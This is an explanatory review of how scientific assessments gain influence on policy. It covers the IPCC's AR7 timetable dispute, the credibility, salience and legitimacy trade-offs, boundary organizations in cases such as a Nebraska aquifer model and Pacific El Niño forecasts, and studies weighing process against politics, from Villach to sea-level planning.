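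Late reports would be less salient to the negotiators who carry out the review, whose technical phase ends in June 2028. Even on the two fastest schedules that governments discussed, only the report on physical science would be ready by then, and the other two would follow between July and October. Opponents of the faster schedule reply that rushing the work would politicize it. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, points out that the IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, which would leave them less than three years. Russia and Saudi Arabia may welcome a delay because they export a great deal of oil, but Kenya, which also opposes the faster schedule, has no such stake, so the complaint about haste is probably more than a pretext.

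The dispute nearly stopped the work, because governments had not agreed on a budget either. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 they approved a budget for 2027 and put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. Skea had said in April that the IPCC could publish all three reports by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the timetable before the end of 2026. He welcomed the budget agreement as a sign of resilience. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, said that work would continue "under very difficult conditions".

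### Four trade-offs in practice

Sarkki and colleagues studied people who work between science and policy on biodiversity and found four trade-offs, including one between speed and quality. In 2011 they held two workshops with 11 participants each and interviewed eight people. Workshop participants told stories about what had made such work succeed or fail, and the researchers looked for conflicts between things that people considered important.

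Policymakers need advice before they decide, but peer review and consultation take time. One policymaker said, "we cannot wait for three years". Other participants recalled the IPCC's 2007 report, which wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The IPCC's opponents used the mistake to argue that its reviewing was inadequate. Participants also said that a right of veto can win governments' support but lets vested interests obstruct the work. Critics say this is now happening with the IPCC's timetable.

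Simplifying an assessment to make its message clearer can make it less credible. A scientist who worked on the third Global Biodiversity Outlook, a UN report, said that its summary left out uncertainties about extinction rates that the scientists had counted among their main findings. The scientist thought that policymakers had wanted strong messages and that the science had lost credibility as a result. But one policymaker called it "completely wrong" to think that policymakers can't deal with ambiguity. This policymaker thought findings presented as absolute truth were harder to use, because officials can only obey or ignore them.

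Governments can easily ignore a report they did not request. Several participants gave this as a reason the Global Biodiversity Assessment failed. But scientists who answer only the questions they are asked may miss new problems. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment popularized the idea of "ecosystem services", the benefits people get from nature, and policymakers then began to ask for research on it.

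Lack of time can weaken an assessment's credibility and salience by keeping the best people away. Universities reward scientists more for publications than for advice. An interviewee described volunteers on Britain's National Ecosystem Assessment who were exhausted after 13 months of a two-year project. Policymakers have similar problems, since their managers may regard long discussions of science as time away from their real work.

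These are the recollections of a small group from one field. Ten of the 22 workshop participants were policymakers, but only one of the eight interviewees was, so much of the interview evidence about what officials want comes from scientists. The study shows that people experience these conflicts, but it cannot show how often they occur or how much they reduce an assessment's influence.

Sarkki and colleagues concluded that most of the trade-offs depend on circumstances and that organizers can often soften them. Scientists who know the policy calendar can start early enough to finish a review on time, or can share interim results, though officials may then commit to a weak early finding. The right balance can also change during a project. Policymakers may welcome uncertainty while they are still defining a problem, then want clear advice once they have to act. By contrast, a project on the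 economics of biodiversity first attracted attention with simple figures in euros, and could be more cautious once it had an audience. In *Adding 'iterativity' to the credibility, relevance, legitimacy*, Sarkki, Tinch and colleagues (2015) later proposed a further attribute to capture such changes.

### Separating the tasks

The US National Assessment of Climate Change eased the conflict between openness and credibility by consulting regional groups before the experts began their analysis. People outside science had the most influence on the questions, where knowledge of local needs is useful and few would call their involvement interference. The experts then had more control over the answers, where outside pressure would most damage credibility.

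This arrangement works best if the questions stay the same. If a drought or a new law changes what users need halfway through, the experts have to reopen the consultation or finish a study that is no longer salient. Eckley suggests involving users again at the end, for example by letting them ask the authors questions or run the assessment's computer model themselves. Cash and colleagues describe the sequence and its purpose, but they do not measure whether participants found the result more legitimate or credible.

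Plant breeders at CIMMYT, an international research centre for maize and wheat, tried dividing the work between experts and users to avoid a common failure of conventional breeding. In conventional breeding, scientists had kept farmers out because they feared that involving them would make it impossible to standardize the trials, and that the results would lose credibility. The new crops performed well in experiments, but they did not suit local conditions or farming methods, and they lacked qualities that farmers wanted, such as tasting good and storing well. Farmers also did not regard the work as legitimate, because they had no say in it.

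CIMMYT's scientists therefore tested several ways of working with farmers. Breeding has four stages: choosing the parent plants, developing traits, developing new varieties and evaluating them. Farmers do all four in traditional breeding, and scientists do all four in conventional scientific breeding. In between, the two groups can share every stage, two stages, or only one, in which farmers help choose among varieties the scientists have developed. The more limited forms leave scientists in control of the stages where they most need standard conditions, while farmers can still reject a crop they would not want to grow or eat. The work was still at an early stage when Cash and colleagues wrote, and they left its effects to future research.

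## How does boundary work keep the three in balance?

Boundary work is the drawing, crossing and managing of the line between experts and the people who use their advice. *Toward a general theory of boundary work* (Clark, Tomich and colleagues, 2010) describes two ways it can go wrong. If the line is too hard to cross, scientists and practitioners learn little from each other. If it disappears, politicians can distort the science to suit their purposes, and the public may see politicians as mouthpieces for technical experts. The Harvard team hoped that careful boundary work could ease the conflicts between salience, credibility and legitimacy by letting users into some parts of the work and keeping them out of others.

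### Gieryn, Jasanoff and Guston

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn used the term "boundary work" in 1983 for how scientists distinguish science from everything else. According to *The case for policy-relevant conservation science*, he described it as a defence that keeps out work scientists consider pseudoscientific. Astronomers who refuse to publish astrology in their journals are doing boundary work in this sense. On Gieryn's account, people draw the line between science and non-science and can move it.

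Sheila Jasanoff applied the idea to scientific advice in government regulation. Suppose a chemical causes tumours in rats at high doses, and an agency has to decide whether low doses endanger people. The agency's expert advisers will settle the matter if everyone treats it as a scientific question, but the decision belongs to officials if everyone treats it as a question of how cautious to be. Companies, campaigners, scientists and officials therefore all have reasons to argue about where science ends and policy begins, and Jasanoff saw the line as the result of their negotiations. She wrote that scientists have to "impose their own boundaries between science and policy" to support their claims to authority. Cash and colleagues add that politicians also want a boundary, because they could hardly claim to represent the public if experts made the decisions.

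The political scientist David Guston wanted to know how a negotiated line could stay stable. In 1999 he published a study of the Office of Technology Transfer, a US government office that helps turn publicly funded medical research into products. He called it a boundary organization, a body that works between science and politics and answers to both. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, as quoted by ResearchImpact, a Canadian network that promotes the use of university research, lists three features of such bodies. They have staff whose job is to manage the boundary, they are clearly accountable to people on each side, and they give both sides a place to produce information together.

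The two sides usually do this by working on a boundary object, a term that Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced in 1989 in a study of amateurs and professionals at a zoology museum in Berkeley. A boundary object is a shared product that each group can use for its own purposes. For example, an amateur naturalist could use a map of where a species lives to plan a collecting trip, and a professional zoologist could use the same map to test a theory.

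Cash and the Harvard team applied these ideas beyond the boundary between science and government. They found similar boundaries between academic disciplines, between national and local authorities, and between scientific knowledge and the knowledge of people who work the land. They point out that the habits that help a group work together can cut it off from others. Hydrologists, for example, save time by using jargon that farmers can't follow.

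### An aquifer model in Nebraska

The High Plains Aquifer lies under much of the US Great Plains, where farmers use its water to grow wheat, corn and cotton and to raise livestock. By 2002, signs that they were pumping too much had been growing for about 25 years.

Cash and colleagues describe how differently a state official and a local landowner might judge the same work on an aquifer. The official may find a state-wide water plan salient, a peer-reviewed survey by the state's geologists credible, and the state's rules legitimate because the state owns the water. The landowner may reply that the plan ignores local concerns, that the geologists do not understand conditions on her land, and that nobody consulted her about rules that affect her livelihood.

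In southwest Nebraska, a water management district that covers several counties has tried to satisfy both kinds of user by involving them in building maps and computer models of the aquifer. The collaboration began in the 1970s and has gone through many rounds.

Farmers, the district and state water managers set the questions. They wanted to know, for example, how quickly the aquifer would shrink if the district capped pumping, or if farmers switched from corn to wheat. These were choices the district or the farmers could make, so the answers were likely to be salient.

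Several groups of scientists then built the models. The US Geological Survey, a federal agency, contributed skill in complex modelling and knowledge of how the local water fits into the whole aquifer. Its scientists also had their work peer-reviewed. Researchers from the University of Nebraska helped combine the hydrology with agronomy and economics, and standardized data from across the state. The district's technicians supplied readings from local wells, so farmers who suspected that outside experts did not know the area could see that the model used measurements from nearby.

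The district manager and the county extension agent, who brings university research to local farmers, acted as brokers. They negotiated who would do what, explained the groups to one another and coordinated the work. They also protected the scientists' control over their own research while making sure the results answered the farmers' questions.

Both brokers answered to two sides. A locally elected board could hire and fire the district manager, who also had to follow state regulations that agencies and courts enforced. Another locally elected board had hired the extension agent, who was also accountable to an academic department at the state university. A manager who ignored the farmers could lose her job, and an agent who let the farmers dictate the results would have to explain herself to other academics. Cash and colleagues think this double accountability made the brokers legitimate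 to both groups. Contracts set out each group's role, and new people could join when new problems arose, such as water quality or the spread of hog farms.

Cash (2001) had earlier found that boundary organizations connected with agricultural extension mediate between science and policy at local, state and national levels. The Nebraska system consisted mostly of existing bodies connected by two well-placed people, rather than a single new organization.

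Cash and colleagues conclude that the process met the thresholds for salience, credibility and legitimacy. They do not report whether farmers pumped less water as a result. The case therefore supports the claim that boundary work can produce information that opposing groups accept, but it is weaker evidence that boundary work can save an aquifer.

Several water districts in Texas had no close ties to university researchers, the Geological Survey or state water managers. By the late 1990s the districts' managers knew they needed to regulate pumping in some way, but without these ties they could not show their voters that regulation was worthwhile or work out which rules would be most effective. At the end of the decade they began to build relationships with state agencies, universities and interest groups to produce models like those elsewhere in the region.

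The contrast fits the Harvard team's argument, but Texas and Nebraska differ in other ways. Texas law gives landowners an unusually strong right to pump the water under their land, which would make it harder to persuade them to accept any limit, however good the model. Better evidence is that the Texas managers themselves decided they didn't have enough usable information and set out to get it.

### Three functions and six mechanisms

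The 2003 paper *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* identifies three functions that brokers like those in Nebraska perform: communication, translation and mediation.

Communication between experts and decision makers has to be active, repeated and inclusive, so one briefing at the end of a project is not enough. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, which advises 19 governments on fisheries, holds meetings where fisheries managers and scientists review the research programme and the form of its advice.

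Translation helps people understand each other. This takes more than a glossary, because people may disagree about what makes a claim convincing as well as use different words. *Volcano alert level systems*, an article on communication during volcanic crises, notes that experts and decision makers often have different standards for reliable evidence, fair procedure and the description of uncertainty.

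Mediation addresses conflicting interests. Two groups can understand each other and still want different things from a study, so someone has to make the process transparent and negotiate how much influence each group will have.

The 2002 paper by Cash and colleagues had a longer list of six mechanisms. They drew it from their cases, from workshops with practitioners and from earlier research, and presented it as a set of hypotheses:

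- The brokers are accountable to both sides, so they have to take both sides' interests into account.
- The two sides work together on boundary objects, such as models, forecasts and reports.
- People from both sides take part. Individuals with experience of both, such as a hydrologist who becomes a water manager, seem especially useful.
- A mediator keeps the boundary selectively open, so that people can cross it for some purposes but not for others.
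- Someone translates technical results for the users, and the users' needs for the scientists.
- Someone coordinates people with complementary expertise, so that a federal agency's model can make use of a district's well readings.

Translation and mediation are on both lists. The 2003 paper treats accountability and boundary objects as features of boundary organizations.

A selectively open boundary addresses the conflict between salience and credibility most directly, because it lets the users of an assessment shape the questions but not the answers. The US National Assessment of Climate Change took this approach. In Nebraska, farmers could ask modellers what a cap on pumping would do, but could not dictate the results.

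Ridley and Alexander (2016), in *Applying gene flow science to environmental policy needs*, describe a similar division at the US Environmental Protection Agency, where they both worked. The agency decides whether companies may sell crops genetically engineered to produce their own pesticide. One concern is that the new genes could spread to wild plants. Scientists in the agency's Office of Pesticide Programs ask the deciding officials what data they need, and discuss those needs with the company. The scientists are supposed to identify every possible effect. The officials then judge whether any is "unreasonable", which is a matter of policy under the pesticide law.

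When a difficult scientific question comes up, the office sends written questions to a standing panel of seven independent scientists, nominated by two national research bodies. The panel discusses them at a public meeting, where anyone may comment, and publishes a report. Ridley and Alexander call the office a boundary organization and treat the panel's reports as boundary objects. However, like the northern cod committee, the office is part of the agency that makes the decision, so its assessments could be biased or look biased. The independent panel reduces this problem, although the office still writes the questions.

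Boundary objects ease the conflicts in another way, by letting the two sides value the same product for different reasons. A water manager on Guam may use a climate forecast to decide quickly how to share out water, while a scientist uses it to understand the climate. The manager cares mostly about salience and legitimacy and the scientist about credibility, but a single forecast can satisfy both. The drawback is that two groups may endorse a report they interpret in incompatible ways and discover the disagreement only when they have to act on it.

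### Seasonal forecasts in the Pacific and southern Africa

Cash and colleagues also compared two systems for using forecasts of El Niño, an irregular warming of the tropical Pacific that can bring drought to some regions and floods to others. El Niño is one phase of a cycle called the El Niño/Southern Oscillation, or ENSO. After a severe El Niño in 1982 and 1983, researchers in the United States and elsewhere worked hard to predict the next ones.

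The Pacific ENSO Applications Center serves Hawaii, Guam and other islands with ties to the United States. Universities in Hawaii and Guam set it up in 1994 together with the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and agencies responsible for water, farming and emergencies. Its staff hold regular meetings and workshops with water managers, farmers, emergency officials and the fishing industry, where they teach these users about El Niño and ask what they need to know.

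Local agencies send the center rainfall and streamflow data, which the scientists feed into their larger models. In return, the agencies get forecasts for familiar places, including how the flow of a particular stream will change or whether one side of an island will be drier than the other. This exchange makes the forecasts both more salient, because they are local, and more credible, because they contain the users' own measurements. The center answers to NOAA through its funding contracts and to local managers, who can stop working with it if the forecasts are not useful.

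No organization did the same job in southern Africa, although the International Research Institute for Climate Prediction, based at Columbia University in New York and funded by NOAA, had begun to do some of it. The institute was struggling as a foreign organization, and researchers who studied it concluded that it had to work more actively with local institutions, which could give the forecasts legitimacy that it could not. Other research found that farmers did not get the forecasts in time and did not know how to interpret them. Some may have been unable to act on them anyway.

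This last problem makes the comparison hard to interpret. Many of the center's users in the Pacific were professional managers in public agencies, whereas a poor farmer in southern Africa may understand a drought forecast but have no money for different seed. A boundary organization could have delivered forecasts earlier and explained them better, but it could not have paid for the seed.

A later programme that supplies satellite data for managing water addressed the problem of foreignness by putting its regional hubs inside respected local institutions. According to *Institutional partnerships enable long-term use of Earth observations in water security*, the location gave the hubs legitimacy, work with leading scientists gave them credibility, and the services were salient because users helped design them. Some local partners found regional or national money to continue the services after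 foreign donors stopped paying.

Anthony Patt worked on the problem of translation in a Harvard study on communicating forecasts in Zimbabwe. A seasonal forecast gives probabilities, for instance that a wet season is more likely than usual. If the season turns out dry, a farmer who heard this as a promise of rain may feel deceived, and the forecasters may lose credibility even though their forecast allowed for a dry season.

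In 2005 Patt, Pablo Suarez and Chiedza Gwata published a survey of subsistence farmers in Zimbabwe, some of whom had attended short workshops about the forecasts. Those who attended were significantly more likely to use the forecasts than farmers who had heard about them in other ways. Farmers who said they had adapted their farming to the forecasts also had significantly better harvests, compared with their usual ones. This evidence is more direct than the Pacific case because it connects a form of boundary work with what people did and with their harvests. But the farmers reported their own use of the forecasts, and those who adapted may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their harvests.

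David Cash, Jonathan Borck and Patt later used the Pacific and southern African cases to criticize what they called the "loading dock" approach, in which scientists decide what to produce, finish it and expect users to collect it. By the time users see the product, they can no longer change the questions or contribute what they know, and they have not seen how the experts reached the answers. A clearer summary or a bigger launch would help only with translation. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, which the delegates had never agreed they wanted, had the same problem.

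### Six kinds of boundary work

A scientist can usually judge a journal article without a broker, while farmers and officials in a dispute over land may need years of mediation. *Boundary Work for Sustainable Development* (Clark, Tomich and colleagues, 2011), the published version of the 2010 paper, distinguishes six kinds of boundary work by how people will use the knowledge and whether it comes from one source or several.

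| Use of the knowledge | One source | Several sources | Users have to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General understanding | Deciding whether to accept a new finding as science | Combining disciplines | Credible |
| A decision by one user | Expert advice | Research done with farmers | Credible and salient |
| Negotiation between several users | Formal assessment | Political bargaining | Credible, salient and legitimate |

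Most of the evidence came from Alternatives to Slash and Burn, a research programme that has worked since 1994 in places such as the Amazon, the Congo Basin and Sumatra. It belongs to the same international network of agricultural research centres as the maize breeders at CIMMYT. The programme aims to raise the incomes of people living at the edges of tropical forests without causing more deforestation.

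To decide whether to accept a new finding, the programme's researchers needed only ordinary scientific methods such as peer review, significance tests and standards for repeating experiments. Combining disciplines was harder. The natural scientists, who dominated the programme, at first tried to handle social questions themselves, and the mediocre results threatened the whole programme's credibility. The programme then hired social scientists to work with them on shared problems and sent both groups on field trips, where they came to respect each other. The two groups agreed on common rules for collecting data and eventually built models that connected new farming methods with deforestation.

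Researchers and farmers had to decide together what to study. They made maps and physical models of the landscape, ran field trials and set up tree nurseries on farms. Some farmers had hoped that taking part would lead to large development projects, which a research programme could not provide, but they stayed involved. Farmers had few formal ways to hold the programme to account, and it relied on informal talks during field visits.

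Advice to governments sometimes called for a stronger boundary. Many local scientists worked for ministries with their own political agendas, and found it hard to separate what they knew as scholars from what their employers required them to say. The programme gave them a group of independent colleagues with whom they could speak as scientists. It also recruited "national champions", whom both scientists and policymakers respected, to its steering group. One of its most useful products for officials was a one-page table comparing the economic, social and environmental effects of different land uses.

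Legitimacy becomes essential when users have opposed interests, as it did in the Harvard team's thought experiment when a second decision maker appeared. The programme wrote the part of the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment on the edges of tropical forests, a subject on which conservation and development groups disagreed. The work needed approval from the programme's steering group, which included national research organizations from the countries concerned, and from the assessment's board, which included both conservation and development groups. Each camp could therefore check that the study did not favour the other.

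The hardest case was Sumberjaya, an upland area of Sumatra where small farmers had cleared rainforest to grow coffee. From the 1970s officials worried that the farms were harming the water supply downstream, and in the early 1990s the police began to evict farmers from protected forest. The government later offered community forestry permits to farmers who met a complicated set of conditions. Progress was slow because the farmers distrusted the government and nobody had agreed on farming methods that would protect both the water and the farmers' incomes.

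The researchers persuaded the local government to let them test different conditions for the permits. They soon found that establishing the facts was not enough. If they had helped only one side, the others would have dismissed them as that side's advocates. So they met farmers, regional officials, campaign groups and national forestry experts separately, listened to their questions, and only later brought them together on neutral ground.

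The researchers' main finding was that coffee farms with a mixture of trees could give farmers an income and protect the water supply. All the parties had doubted this, and the researchers' open way of working helped change their minds. The permit agreements, which the parties accepted as a fair contract, became a boundary object with legal force. Four years after the researchers became involved, an independent analysis found that the new permit system had contributed significantly to sustainable development in the area.

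The six kinds give organizers more guidance than a general instruction to involve users. An organizer advising one ministry can concentrate on relevance and sound science, but one whose report will inform a negotiation has to convince every party that the process is fair. The classification helps only if organizers judge their situation correctly. A minister may look like the only user until farmers, companies or another ministry challenge the decision.

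The evidence has limits too. One main source was a review of the programme that Clark had led, which included interviews with 74 people, but the other was an online self-assessment by 42 of the programme's own researchers, run by Tomich. Two other members of the study team worked at the World Agroforestry Centre, the parent organization of the work in Sumberjaya. The team looked for the kinds of boundary work that had contributed to the programme's successes, so the study cannot show how often the same methods fail.

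It also casts doubt on one of the six mechanisms. Cash and colleagues had called accountability to both sides "critical", and Guston had made it part of the definition of a boundary organization. Yet in the most political disputes, Clark and colleagues found almost no formal accountability, probably because no institution could have enforced it. The work succeeded because the programme was committed to treating everyone fairly and people trusted a few individuals, some of whom took personal risks. Clark and colleagues concluded that where some parties have much more power than others, boundary work has to deal openly with power as well as information. They could not say whether the arrangement in Sumberjaya would last once those individuals left, though by then the legal permits might partly replace the trust it had depended on.

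## How much of an assessment's influence comes from its process, and how much from politics?

A rival to the process explanation is that governments act for their own reasons and use whichever assessment is available. An assessment that appears just as governments become willing to act will look influential regardless of how its organizers ran it. Observers may then credit careful boundary work with effects that came from an election, a hot summer or a treaty on another subject.

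The Harvard project's researchers reached different conclusions. According to Clark and colleagues' summary of the 2006 book, Wendy Torrance and Stacy VanDeveer each linked the growing influence of a series of assessments largely to changes in politics rather than to changes in the assessments. Liliana Andonova found that two countries responded differently because the assessors had worked differently in each.

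### Villach, 1980 and 1985

Eighty-nine scientists from 29 countries and three international organizations met in Villach, Austria, in October 1985 to assess the greenhouse effect. Attendees remember the meeting as the moment climate change became a political issue. The science writer Fred Pearce wrote in an anniversary article, quoted on the climate history website All Our Yesterdays, that the conference "became the spark that lit today's burning concern about global warming".

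Torrance had examined this story in a paper for the project, *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change*, which she published under the name Wendy Franz (Franz 1997). The paper tested three common explanations for the conference's importance: that scientists had reached a new consensus, that they had redefined the problem to include gases other than carbon dioxide, and that they came from many countries.

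The first explanation fails. The same three organizations had sponsored a conference in the same town in 1980, and in both years the participants expected a doubling of carbon dioxide to warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The background report for 1985 gave a slightly wider range and projected that carbon dioxide would rise a little more slowly than the 1980 participants had expected. But the 1980 participants thought it too early to plan for controlling carbon dioxide and asked for more research. The 1985 participants said that policies on energy and fossil fuels could profoundly affect future warming, and told the sponsors to start considering a global treaty if necessary.

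Greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide did make the problem seem more urgent. Methane, nitrous oxide, chlorofluorocarbons and ozone were together almost as important as carbon dioxide, so the equivalent of a doubling of carbon dioxide might arrive by 2030. Participants told Franz that they suddenly saw warming as something that would happen in their own lifetimes. But a US National Research Council report had already stressed these gases in 1983 and still advised against quick action. Thomas Malone, who had worked on that study, recommended "caution not panic" to Congress in 1984. At Villach a year later, he announced that he had changed his mind and wanted a climate treaty.

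The other greenhouse gases can't fully explain Malone's reversal, since the 1983 study had already covered them. Franz points to the ozone layer treaty that governments adopted in March 1985. The 1983 report had used ozone as an example of how slowly countries cooperate on the environment. Two years later, Malone and others at Villach could cite the treaty as evidence that countries would act.

The process also encouraged bolder advice. The scientists attended as individuals, and the sponsors asked them to set aside their national views. Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN Environment Programme and wanted to follow the ozone treaty with one on climate, pressed them for policy recommendations. The sponsors had also invited engineers and biologists who were new to the subject and found it alarming. Some participants had heard from officials who had decisions to make. For example, an official from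 the Canadian province of Alberta had asked James Bruce, the conference chair, whether the province was wasting money by rescuing drought-stricken farms in an area that might stay dry.

### From Villach to Toronto

The leaders of the Villach conference made little effort to publicize its conclusions, so Franz traced how they spread. The clearest route was the World Commission on Environment and Development, chaired by the Norwegian politician Gro Harlem Brundtland. Its 1987 report, *Our Common Future*, took its account of climate change almost entirely from Villach. Gordon Goodman, a key participant at Villach, advised the commission on energy, and several observers credit him with drafting the climate passages. The publisher reprinted the report six times that year. This is good evidence of influence because Franz identifies both what changed and who probably changed it.

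Officials at the US Department of Energy complained loudly about the Villach conference, which drew more attention to it. They considered its report inadequate because government officials had not prepared it. Other US agencies wanted to negotiate a treaty, and as a compromise the government supported the creation of the IPCC, whose scientists would be nominated by governments. The independence that had freed the Villach scientists to give bold advice therefore reduced their legitimacy with an important audience, which then helped bring about a more official process.

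Climate change reached a much wider public in June 1988, when 341 delegates from 46 countries met in Toronto and called for a cut of about 20% in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Scientists from the Villach group had held two workshops in 1987 to prepare policy advice, and one of the scientists wrote a background paper for Toronto. The workshops had concluded that keeping warming to 0.1°C per decade could require a cut of up to 66%. The politicians took up the scientists' idea of setting a target with a date, but not their number. The 20% figure probably came from a working group on energy, which expected to achieve half the cut through efficiency and half through cleaner sources, and from pressure by environmental groups.

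The weather helped too. A severe heat wave struck the United States that June, and so many journalists came to Toronto that the organizers had to add press rooms. This only partly supports the political explanation, because Canada had offered in May 1986, two years before the heat wave, to host the conference. Without a conference and a proposed target to report on, the journalists might have written only about the weather.

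Franz suggests that the assessments may have been "intervening variables". The success of the ozone talks may have made the Villach scientists bolder and, separately, made governments readier to discuss a climate treaty. Villach would then have passed on some of the ozone treaty's influence, and observers would also credit it with changes that the treaty was producing anyway. To separate these effects, a researcher would need to know how governments would have behaved after the ozone treaty if the 1985 conference had repeated the cautious advice of 1980.

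### Acid rain in Central and Eastern Europe

The case in *European Politics with a Scientific Face* (VanDeveer, 1998) favours politics more strongly. VanDeveer studied smaller and poorer members of the European convention on cross-border air pollution, many of them formerly communist. These countries differed from the leading countries in how much research they contributed, how they used assessments to form their foreign policy, and whether they had institutions linking science to policymaking. They also differed in how much air pollution mattered to them compared with larger political and economic problems.

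Officials in these countries nevertheless paid attention to the assessments, because they could learn from them where European policy was heading. When the more powerful countries agreed on which assessments they needed and for what purpose, officials elsewhere concluded that new rules were likely and that they should prepare. A Slovak official, for example, might respond to a report on sulphur without finding its science especially convincing, and a joint announcement by Germany and its neighbours might have had the same effect.

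The framework can accommodate this political influence, since a report on what the European Union will soon require is highly salient to an official whose country wants to join. Politics would then affect decisions through attributions of salience, credibility and legitimacy, and the two explanations would no longer compete. But organizers would control less of what makes an assessment influential, because they cannot make a country want membership, although they can make a report more salient by asking users what they need to know.

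VanDeveer also considered factors other than politics. In a chapter of one of the project's companion books, he examined how the issue was framed in the same countries, who took part and whether they had the capacity to do so. Organizers can influence all three to some extent.

### Poland and Bulgaria

Andonova studied two countries that were preparing to join the European Union and had to bring their air-quality laws into line with its rules. The Union and the World Bank commissioned economic assessments for them. Air-quality rules cost some groups more than others, so the groups with the most to lose have a reason to dispute the assessments' figures.

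In *Doing is Believing*, an earlier paper from the project, she argues that people with opposed interests will accept findings only if the assessors consult them widely during the work, and she finds support for this in the two countries. In the book she attributes the different responses of Polish and Bulgarian actors to differences at every stage, from data collection to the final reports.

This comparison is valuable because both governments were under similar outside pressure, but the countries differed in other ways. Poland was richer, and it joined the Union in 2004, three years before Bulgaria. Andonova also finds that broad participation is hard to achieve without well-developed institutions that can bring in the relevant groups while keeping expertise separate from politics. If one country had better institutions, they might have improved both the assessment and the government's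 ability to act on it. The consultation would then partly reflect a political difference that the comparison seems to rule out.

VanDeveer and Andonova may disagree less than they appear to. Suppose an assessment changes policy only if its organizers consult well and the government is ready to act. A researcher who follows well-run assessments through a political upheaval will conclude that politics made the difference, while one who compares good and bad consultation in two countries that are both ready to act will conclude that process did. Both will be right about their own cases, but neither can say what share of the influence came from process, because the assessment would have had no influence if either condition had been missing. Each study could best detect the factor that varied most in its cases, which was politics in VanDeveer's countries, as communism collapsed, and process in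 Andonova's, which faced much the same demands from Brussels.

### From regional science to a global treaty

Persistent organic pollutants are chemicals such as DDT that break down slowly, build up in animals and can travel thousands of kilometres. Assessments of these chemicals under the convention on cross-border air pollution concentrated on Europe and North America. More than 120 countries then negotiated a global treaty, the Stockholm Convention, which they concluded in 2001.

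Noelle Eckley Selin, who wrote the account of the Copenhagen workshop under the name Eckley, asked why these regional assessments had so much influence on the global talks. Under the threshold rule, one would expect them to have trouble, since most governments had no part in producing them. *From Regional to Global Assessment* (Selin 2000) concludes that organizers can avoid the problems of credibility and legitimacy with the right strategies. Selin considers salience the more serious long-term risk. Regional assessments can help put an issue on the global agenda and build consensus, but they may not give every country information it can use. For example, a country that sprays DDT against malaria needs to know what else would work, which it can't learn from a study of residues in the Arctic.

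Politics could also explain the assessment's influence. The governments that had negotiated the regional agreement already had a position, and some of them were powerful. Selin and Eckley (2003) describe scientific and political activities in this field as intrinsically linked, so it is doubtful that anyone could measure the effect of the science alone.

The rules of a treaty can also matter. Selin (1999), in *Drawing Lessons About Science-Policy Institutions*, compared work on these pollutants with work on sulphur under the air pollution convention. Assessments were more effective when negotiators were confident that they would revisit their decisions later. A negotiator can accept an uncertain finding more easily if she can correct a mistake later. Governments write such rules into a treaty, and assessors cannot create them by consulting more people, but the rules last longer than a favourable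 political mood.

### Sea-level rise in Maine and Hawai'i

The assessments that Susanne Moser studied had much less visible effects. In *Talk Globally, Walk Locally*, Moser (1998) found "rather scant concern" about sea-level rise among coastal managers in the United States, especially below the national level. Projections of sea-level rise should have interested managers in Maine and Hawai'i, since both states have long coastlines and expensive property near the water.

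She concluded that relevant and credible information has to reach people with real power to decide, and has to bear on problems they already face. A county engineer repairing a road after a storm may have little use for a global average for 2100, but might want to know how high to build the new culvert. In both states, people concerned about a particular stretch of coast had begun to form coalitions across agencies and levels of government. The projections had little direct effect on policy, but they contributed to slow changes of this kind, more in one state than in the other. Moser (2005) later argued that assessors should study the local constraints on decision makers, because this could improve a community's response even while the climate science remained uncertain.

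Both states have since done much more. *Preparing for a Changing Climate*, a survey of decision makers in Maine's coastal communities, found that towns were including climate change in their general plans and dealing with its effects on roads, culverts and waterfronts. UHERO's *Assessing the Risks of Sea Level Rise*, from an economic research group at the University of Hawai'i, cites a state climate commission's projections that sea level will rise 0.7 to 1.5 feet by 2050, which a county engineer can use far more easily than a global average.

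The early projections may have helped make this possible. But in the meantime there were also several new IPCC reports, more flooding and erosion, and a long national argument about climate change. It is therefore risky to defend an assessment that seems to have failed by saying that its influence will come later. Supporters can always say this, and when something finally changes, there will be many other possible causes.

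### The editors' nine conclusions

These five studies bear unevenly on the editors' five supported conclusions and four speculative ones.

| Conclusion | Editors' grade | Evidence from these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments differ in the kind of influence they have | Supported | Villach changed the agenda; in Maine and Hawai'i the effects were slow and indirect |
| Influence varies between audiences | Supported | The Brundtland commission adopted Villach's findings, and the US Department of Energy attacked them |
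| Judgements of salience, credibility and legitimacy reflect each audience's relationship to the assessment | Supported | The Department objected that government officials had not prepared the Villach report |
| Influential assessments involve their users in producing knowledge | Supported | Poland and Bulgaria fit well; Villach, where scientists set aside national views, fits less well |
| Success depends on building people's capacity | Supported | Acid rain assessments gained influence in countries with limited capacity once politics changed |
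| The institution in charge affects influence | Speculative | International sponsors gave the Villach scientists unusual freedom |
| The three judgements carry over poorly from global to local level | Speculative | Coastal managers showed little concern about sea-level projections |
| Competing information affects influence | Speculative | Villach had influence despite the cautious US report of 1983 |
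| Assessors can learn to do better | Speculative | The Villach group moved from general warnings to targets within two years |

The first two conclusions are the safest because they describe what happened and hold whether process or politics was the cause. The fourth and fifth are claims about what makes an assessment influential, and each fits at least one case poorly. Some of the speculative ideas look about as well supported here as the fifth conclusion.

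### What the cases can show about cause

Although the editors left hypothesis testing to others, they included assessments with little influence as well as successes. This is a strength, because a study of successes alone could not show what failures lacked. But the cases differed in many ways. Between the two Villach conferences, the participants changed, estimates for greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide became more alarming, and governments adopted the ozone treaty, so comparing the two conferences cannot show which change mattered most.

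Hindsight is a further problem. Franz interviewed participants in 1997, twelve years after Villach, when the importance of climate change was widely recognized. Her interviewees included Clark and Jäger, two leaders of the Harvard project who had both worked on the Villach assessments. People who took part in a famous meeting have reason to remember it as decisive. Franz's account is more convincing than those memories because she checked them against the published reports. She concluded that the scientific consensus was much less new than many participants believed.

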